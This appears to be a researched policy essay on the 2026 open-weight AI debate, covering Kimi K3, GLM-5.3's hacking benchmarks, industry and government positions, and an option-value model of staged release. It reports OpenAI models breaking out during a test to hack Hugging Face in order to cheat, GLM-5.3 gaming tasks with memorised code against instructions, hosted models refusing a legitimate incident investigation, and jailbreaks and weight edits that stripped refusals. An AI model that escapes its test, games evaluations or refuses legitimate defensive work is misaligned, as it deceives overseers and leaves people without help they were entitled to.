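K3 worried Washington because it was capable and would soon be free to download. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models overall.

K3 was clearly behind the most capable American models at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 while it was still only a hosted model. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights came out, though neither institute could have stopped a Chinese company from releasing them. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step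 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, but the simulated network had no active defenders. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Its release would therefore give attackers a better open-weight model than they had before, but one much weaker than the best closed models.

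American officials had more influence over users in the United States. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report of 20 July, says officials were considering regulatory pressure, security warnings and limits on government purchases, but not necessarily an outright ban. Lawfare described talk of an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table".

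Another option was to add Moonshot to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Companies need a licence to supply American technology to the foreign organisations on this list. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies. Listing Moonshot could have made it harder for the company to build its next model, but would not have removed K3 from anyone's computer.

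### The letter of 24 July

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the text of the companies' letter. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 25 signatories when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but did so that weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

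Many of the signatories profit when people run open-weight models. Nvidia sells the processors, while Microsoft, Amazon and dozens of smaller companies rent out machines or serve other developers' models. Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and Runway signed even though each had lost control of a model it wanted to restrict or withdraw.

The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let a company or university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. This creates competition among developers and among the businesses that sell chips, hosting and applications. Customers can keep their own data and adapt a model to their needs without depending on one provider.

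On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that open weights let many outsiders examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They add that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

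They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer no longer controls them and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They accept the facts behind the case against releasing weights but oppose a ban. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique, while agreeing that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

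The evidence so far supports half of the claim about outside scrutiny. Researchers with access to weights have discovered how easily people can remove safeguards, but nobody has yet found a reliable fix for refusals that a user can train away. In open-source software, by contrast, maintainers can usually fix a bug that a volunteer finds, and most users eventually install the fix.

### What a permanent copy is worth

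The US government provided the strongest support for owning a copy when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June. Afterwards, at a G7 lunch attended by Donald Trump, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned about a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". *Model Panic*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, says the episode revealed a "kill switch" and helped Chinese developers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that any business anywhere could download. A hospital or ministry that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it whatever Washington, Beijing or Z.ai later decided.

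Permanence also helps researchers check each other's work. Now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, other researchers can no longer exactly repeat the half of Qi and colleagues' study that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they can repeat the half that used Llama 2-Chat for as long as somebody keeps the file. Even before a hosted model is retired, its host may patch or otherwise change it, so two teams testing a model under the same name may be testing different versions.

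No single company decides who may use a published model. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released its weights. If one of them banned a customer or went out of business, the customer could move to another.

Most people would need such a provider, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. The eight H200 processors that Saxe proposed for GLM-5.2 have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, which is too little even to hold K3. For most users, permanence therefore means being able to choose among hosts, and governments can put pressure on hosts. Moonshot can too, because K3's licence requires a hosting business to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once the business and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any twelve months.

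A permanent copy also becomes outdated. Its owner can keep the current model, but getting the next one depends on the developer and the developer's government. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* discusses a Chinese proposal for new export controls, which has made foreign companies afraid that Beijing could cut off the supply. Thorbecke doesn't think Beijing is doing so now. If it did, people would keep every Chinese model they had already downloaded, just as they would after an American ban, but they would have to find their next model somewhere else.

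### An investigation that hosted models refused

A break-in gave Hugging Face a practical reason to want its own copy of a model that July. Over a weekend, an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into its systems, stole several credentials and moved through its internal computer clusters. The company announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI later explained that its own models had gained internet access during a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat.

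The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack from it, which meant sending them real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), hosted models blocked these requests because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that a later account identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work". The stricter classifier that Anthropic had added to Fable 5 two weeks earlier may have contributed to these refusals.

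Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days it would normally have needed, and it didn't have to send the stolen credentials to another company. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

This is good evidence for the signatories' argument about defence, and the attack supports their warning that closed models are not safe by default. The damage came from models whose weights OpenAI had kept private, and an open-weight model helped repair it. Still, Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A host could approve security teams in advance and relax its safeguards for them. That would have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the log to an outside company, and the host would still have decided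 who counted as a defender.

Hugging Face also did not need everyone else to have GLM-5.2. In principle, a developer could give weights only to approved security teams. But the weights could still leak, as LLaMA's did, and a small company without good connections would probably be among the last to get approval.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that White House AI adviser David Sacks and others had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous abilities a public good.

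He opposed a ban on Chinese models in American companies for a practical reason. The criminals, terrorists and authoritarian governments he worries about are mostly not legitimate US businesses, so a ban would shield Anthropic from competition without keeping K3 from any of them. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's, and publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trained in secret for the army.

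Amodei asked for stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would cover hacking, biology and the model's tendency to behave dangerously. He thinks the tests would work only if they were global, and that China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too.

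He accepted much of what the signatories had written about competition and customers' control. But he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon. A vaccine would take years to develop, manufacture and distribute, even in the best case.

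If a hosted model fails the tests Amodei proposes, its developer can add filters and try again, but a developer that planned to publish weights may have to keep them private. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay, points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei's position could then rule out publishing the best models, even though he opposes banning all open-weight models. A piece in Tech Policy Press openly accepts this, arguing that mandatory reviews only have force if governments ban the models that fail. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who makes the usual objection that a US ban would stop legitimate users while attackers abroad downloaded the weights.

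### OpenAI and the defender's window

OpenAI signed the letter, and had made a similar case when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presented the release as a way to keep AI from being concentrated in the hands of a few. But OpenAI does not publish the weights of its strongest models, and its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" in a response to Kimi because he thinks they discourage investment in the most advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that he had misunderstood how markets create value.

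In mid-August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that earlier in 2026 OpenAI had begun releasing its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders. Since then, he wrote, other companies had published open-weight models whose abilities were only a few months behind. He expected another open-weight model at the end of August to make the threat considerably worse, and The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* noted that his post linked to GLM-5.3. Brockman told companies to use the time they had to find and fix their own weaknesses, but he did not ask anyone to stop the release.

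Brockman and Amodei are both concerned with how long defenders need. Suppose that defenders get a new ability L months before attackers can download it, and that they need D months to protect themselves. They are then exposed for

D − L

months, or not at all if L is larger than D. With a lead of six months, a company that repairs its software in two months is safe from that ability. A hospital that needs 18 months is exposed for a year. If a vaccine takes three years, the public is exposed for two and a half. Except for the six-month lead, which is close to current estimates of the capability lag, these numbers are invented, but they show why Brockman can be hopeful about software while Amodei is afraid of biology.

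The lead also differs between defenders. A company in OpenAI's programme may have six months, while one outside it may first get to use such a model on the same day as attackers. In that case L = 0, and the company gains nothing from the delay. The signatories' argument for wide access is most persuasive for such defenders, and Brockman answers that they should apply for approval now.

He also believes that AI may eventually help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI is training models to write very secure code, and he hopes that the models' skill at mathematical proof will let companies verify that software is safe. Neither would help much with old hospital systems that nobody has time to replace.

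### US policy since 2024

The US government first studied the question in detail when open-weight models were much weaker. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found that the evidence at the time did not justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

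In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on some closed models. The controls exempted closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and all open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. A developer could therefore put even the largest model outside the rule by publishing its weights. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration has not enforced the controls. In August 2025 the administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States was committed to supporting open-weight models, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025).

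On 4 August 2026, the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models. It did not plan to publish the framework, but people familiar with it spoke to American reporters. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of those reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities before release. The framework leaves out American open-weight models, though officials might include them later if their abilities improved sharply.

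This may be reasonable if no American open-weight model is yet strong enough to worry about. But it is a poor general rule, because review before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

By November 2026 the administration had still not restricted Chinese open-weight models or punished their developers. *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says officials were discussing a milder rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use such models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen.

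Export controls still work on things that a government can stop at a border or demand from a known company, such as advanced chips, the machines that make them, and weights that a developer has kept private. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the controls can still reduce the risk if they target the right chokepoints. Amodei favours controls on chips partly because they limit the models that Chinese companies can train, and hence publish. According to an article in Just Security, controls on chipmaking equipment impose real costs and delays, but are unlikely to determine who leads in AI when innovation spreads through open weights. At best, then, export controls can delay the model that comes after K3.

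### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. CAISI already measures how far the Chinese models trail the frontier, and in May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Researchers could also test whether defenders with a given model repair software faster than attackers with the same model can exploit it. The companies already agree about the danger of hacking. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

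Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and that this could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Someone who cares that much about ownership may accept more crime to have it, and no test can show how much more is acceptable.

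People also disagree about the burden of proof. The letter's signatories want protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for harm would be easier to defend if developers could withdraw the model that caused it. But restrictions can do permanent harm too. If a ban keeps a useful model from medical researchers for two years, lifting it won't undo the delay for patients who needed the results sooner.

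The Astral Codex Ten author is neutral and would wait. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks a first, limited disaster would lead governments to ban open weights. He admits there may be no small biological attack to serve as a warning, because such attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast. Even if there is one, the ban would apply only to later models, so his plan works only if the last model published before the ban is still tolerable after others have modified it for years.

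## GLM-5.3: two weeks as a hosted service, then public weights

GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was the open-weight model that Greg Brockman expected at the end of August 2026. Z.ai launched it as a hosted service on Friday 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls. During that time, Z.ai could still revoke access, monitor use and patch the model. It then published the weights as planned, although it had found in its own tests that GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

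### A better hacker than Z.ai expected

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. All of the improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai did more of this training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai was apparently surprised by how much better the model also became at exploiting them.

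| Z.ai's published results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Exploit tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was less than a point ahead of the best American models at finding flaws and far behind them at exploiting flaws. The results are not perfectly comparable. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technical review of the release, points out that Z.ai does not list the American models among those it tested itself on ExploitGym, so their figures must come from elsewhere. Z.ai also adjusted the six hours for how fast each model produces text, so they are not clock time.

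Memorisation may also have inflated the scores for finding flaws. Irregular, an AI security company, planted flaws in open-source code and tested whether GLM-5.3 could find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect a change without identifying why it is dangerous. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code in this way.

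### What happened during the delay

Z.ai let customers use the hosted model but limited its most sensitive exploit functions to vetted security partners working in controlled environments. It said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. When Z.ai released the weights, the trained refusals were the only one of these safeguards that came with them.

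Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes him from a Reuters report. Z.ai acknowledged on X that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used them.

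The model card reports results on 16 benchmarks, but none from Z.ai's safety evaluation with security partners. It also doesn't specify what result would have made Z.ai cancel the release, or what, if anything, Z.ai changed in the model between the launch and the release of the weights. A year earlier, OpenAI had published far more about its tests of gpt-oss.

Defenders got some use out of the launch. On 14 August Z.ai opened a public list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, and it rated more than 1,000 of the vulnerabilities high or critical. It also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model. A maintainer who heard about a serious flaw that day had up to two weeks to fix it before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

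*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article published on DeepLearning.AI's site while the full model's weights were still pending, reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic later used the smaller version to build a working exploit.

### The licence and the first week of downloads

According to noze, Z.ai published the full model's weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. That would mean it kept them private for 11 days after the launch.

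The licence is nearly the same as the MIT licence, a short and very permissive standard text. Z.ai added one condition for businesses that let others run or fine-tune the model as a service. If such a business and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in any twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

In principle, this gives Z.ai a say over the largest cloud companies, which could monitor many users. But a company earning $9 billion can offer GLM-5.3 to anyone without a review. The condition also exempts companies that build the model into their own products. GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence, without this condition.

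By 2 September, Hugging Face showed 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of Flash, and other developers had already published compressed versions. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several developers also released altered versions within days of the launch. The refusals that Z.ai spent eleven or fourteen days preparing therefore lasted about a week in the versions other people shared.

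Hardware still limits who can run GLM-5.3 privately. It has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so it fits on the eight H200 processors that Saxe had in mind for GLM-5.2. At 4 bits it needs about 377 gigabytes, and Flash needs about 160. Both are too large for an ordinary laptop, but a small company could run them. In July, CAISI, the US testing centre, used rented processors of this class to test GLM-5.2.

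### What outsiders found after the release

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Kumari, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier on its combined hacking benchmarks.

On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The report compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders since April. In 410 attempts each on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so each model presumably made ten attempts per task. If all the attempts were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference of six. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent,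 which makes the comparison even less precise. The two models were about equally good on this test, but GLM-5.3's success rate of 12% is well short of reliable.

On a second set of 100 exploit tasks from Anthropic, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at only four, but GLM-5.2 had succeeded at none. Two other examples from Anthropic suggest how much expert time the model can save. In one session with a researcher, GLM-5.3 found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. The model worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of the researcher's attention. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. Flash combined two flaws that were already public, which took eight hours of its work and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic chose which successes to describe, so these two examples don't show how often such attempts fail.

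GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but simple techniques that left the weights unchanged got it to cooperate in 64% or 92% of cases, and a copy with altered weights cooperated every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, removing the safeguards lowered refusals from over 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability barely changed. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on, though that comparison is partly between a hosted model and a downloaded one.

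Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models, and a good free competitor threatens that business. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) presents the report as part of a dispute with Nvidia's chief executive in which both sides have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic also wants governments to test successors to GLM-5.3, as Amodei had proposed in July.

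CAISI has nothing to sell, however, and others reached similar conclusions about the model's ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, which agrees with Z.ai's own figures, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment on Irregular's report.

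Irregular also found a fault that matters to honest users. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. Z.ai can no longer correct this in copies that people have already downloaded.

All of these results come from tests. They show what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3, not that anyone has used it in an attack. Axios's August report mentioned a real attack on Taiwan's government using open-source AI agents, but researchers had described that attack before GLM-5.3's weights were public. If criminals are now using private copies, Z.ai has no records that would reveal it.

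### How far open-weight models trail

CAISI's four-month figure is an estimate of capability lag, the time between when an ability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. To measure it, a tester finds the closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counts the months between their release dates, so the estimate depends on which tests are used.

The UK AI Security Institute published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, before it had tested Kimi K3. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a longer simulated attack on a company network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January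 and September 2025.

CAISI combines several benchmarks into a single score. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. The lag is how long ago the best American model had the open-weight model's current score. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, but only with the older GPT-5.2 overall.

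| Open-weight model | Tester | What it tested | Closed models at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
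| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Combined hacking benchmarks | Not given | About 4 months |

A developer's claims and press reports can make the lag look shorter. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out tasks, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 clearly weaker than both at hacking. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to get the most out of them.

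AISI also warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on one benchmark, in Anthropic's own test, about four and a half months after Mythos Preview appeared. It has not caught up with the models released after Mythos Preview.

The lag between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones gives defenders with access to the closed models time to prepare. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 existed. A shorter lag leaves less time for this and makes withholding weights less useful. If another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model four months later, the first developer can prevent at most four months of harm by keeping its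 own weights private.

Better security is clearly necessary, but the lag also depends partly on whether developers withhold their models. Some people conclude that withholding is pointless, and a column in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should spend their effort on better security instead. But Z.ai could have delayed attackers in August by keeping GLM-5.3 as a hosted service. Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% on ExploitBench to GLM-5.3's 54.4%, and in the joint American and British test it had not achieved the most serious kind of exploit on any of the 41 tasks. Attackers who wanted an open-weight model as good as GLM-5.3 would have had to wait for somebody else to publish one, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

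### The value of being able to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a step that cannot be undone is worth less than it seems if useful information will arrive later. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year. If it builds the dam now and then learns that the valley was more valuable than the electricity, it can do very little about it. The government should therefore build only if the dam's expected value exceeds its expected cost by some margin, even if the government doesn't mind risk. That margin is called option value, the value of keeping an option open.

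A developer cannot undo publishing a model's weights, but if it only hosts the model, it can still publish them later. Waiting has option value only if the developer may learn something and can act on it.

Suppose that a model brings a benefit of 10 a month, in any unit, and has a 0.2 probability of also doing 100 a month of harm. Nobody knows at the start whether it is harmful, but everyone finds out after one month, and a host can then switch it off. Some of the harm may continue after that, for instance because attackers kept the exploits they already had or had distilled the model. λ is the share of the harm that continues, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

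If the developer publishes the weights at once, the expected result over 12 months is

12 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 × 100 = −120

If it hosts the model, the first month is worth 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −10. With a probability of 0.8 the model is harmless and brings 110 over the remaining 11 months. With a probability of 0.2 the host switches it off, which ends the benefit and leaves harm of 100λ a month. The total is

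−10 + 0.8 × 110 − 0.2 × 1,100λ = 78 − 220λ

If switching the model off ends all the harm, hosting is worth 78 and publishing is worth −120, a difference of 198. If half of the harm continues, hosting is worth −32, which is still much better than publishing. The two choices are equal when 90% of the harm continues (λ = 0.9), because switching off a harmful model then prevents 10 a month of harm but also gives up 10 a month of benefit.

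If λ is above 0.9, the host does better to leave even a harmful model running, which has the same result as publishing the weights. Under these assumptions, hosting can never be worse than publishing, as is generally true of an option that can be kept without loss. Anyone arguing that hosted access leaks nearly as much as published weights would have to show that λ is close to 0.9, so that the option to shut the model down is worth almost nothing.

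### The same example with a short lag

Now suppose that another developer will publish a comparable model after four months, whatever the first developer does. From then on people have the same benefits and suffer the same harm either way, so only the first four months matter. Publishing at once is worth

4 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 × 100 = −40

and hosting is worth

−10 + 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 300λ = 14 − 60λ

Hosting and publishing are still equal when λ is 0.9. But if switching off ends all the harm, hosting is now only 54 better than publishing, down from 198. In this example, a short lag shrinks the difference between the two choices but doesn't change which is better.

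For a lag of L months, the advantage of hosting is

(L − 1) × (18 − 20λ)

because the two choices differ only after the first month. With λ at 0, AISI's earlier lag of 6 to 10 months gives an advantage of 90 to 162. Its newer estimate of 4 to 7 months gives 54 to 108.

Slow learning reduces the advantage of hosting as much as a short lag does. With a four-month lag, the advantage falls from 54 to 18 if the developer needs three months to discover that the model is harmful, and to zero if it needs four. A developer therefore benefits from hosting a model only if it notices misuse quickly, and Anthropic's records show that hosts often notice it late.

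The example is simplified, and its probability and amounts are invented. In it, harm is the same every month, although a real attack might do most of its damage in one day. The evidence after one month is always correct, and the host always acts on it. Hosted and published models do equal harm in the first month. A host's filters would probably prevent some of that harm, which would make hosting look better. The second developer publishes regardless of what the first has discovered. If the discovery persuaded it to wait, the lag and the advantage of hosting would both grow.

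### If open weights are worth more

Suppose published weights are worth 20 a month, twice as much as hosted access. Assuming that they bring no more benefit than a hosted model would be the assumption most unfair to open weights, and the hospitals, researchers and security teams in earlier sections would reject it.

The developer now also has a reason to host the model for a month first and publish the weights only if it proves harmless. The table gives the expected values when λ is 0.

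| What the developer does | No comparable open model for 12 months | Comparable open model after 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 0 | 0 |
| Hosts throughout | 78 | 14 |
| Hosts for one month, then publishes if the model is harmless | 166 | 38 |
| Hosts for one month, then publishes regardless | −10 | −10 |

With an extra benefit, publishing at once compares much better with hosting throughout, and the lag affects which choice is better. The two options are equal at a λ of about 0.35 when there is no comparable model, and at about 0.23 when one arrives after four months. If the extra benefit were above 16.5 a month over the full year, or above 13.5 with the four-month lag, publishing at once would be better even if switching off the hosted service ended all the harm. Someone who values open weights that highly can accept the whole argument about irreversibility and still prefer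 to publish.

But hosting the model first and then deciding whether to release the weights has the best result in both columns. It loses one month of the extra benefit and avoids most of the harm if the model turns out badly. This argument for staged release doesn't depend on opposing open weights.

The last row is relevant to GLM-5.3. A developer that waits a month and then publishes the weights regardless of what it has learned does slightly worse than one that publishes at once, because it has delayed the benefit and avoided none of the harm. The example doesn't count the help such a delay can give defenders, who may use the time to fix their software. But the delay has option value only if the developer might decide not to publish.

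Z.ai announced the length of the delay on launch day, ended it early, and gave no condition for stopping in its model card, though it may still have been prepared to cancel the release of the weights. Two weeks also left very little time for outside assessments. If the weights came out on 25 August, CAISI's assessment appeared 23 days later and Anthropic's 35 days later. Irregular and Japan's institute took about two months.

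Outside testers do not always need that long, as CAISI and AISI showed in July with the hosted Kimi K3. Z.ai could have invited them to test GLM-5.3 during the delay and waited for the results before releasing the weights. It could also have let them test altered copies on its own machines, as Casper and colleagues suggest for auditors.

The later assessments probably would not have changed Z.ai's mind, because they mostly confirmed what the company already knew when it set the date. On 14 August it had published figures showing that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits. It must also have expected people to remove the refusals, as they had done with every popular open-weight model before.
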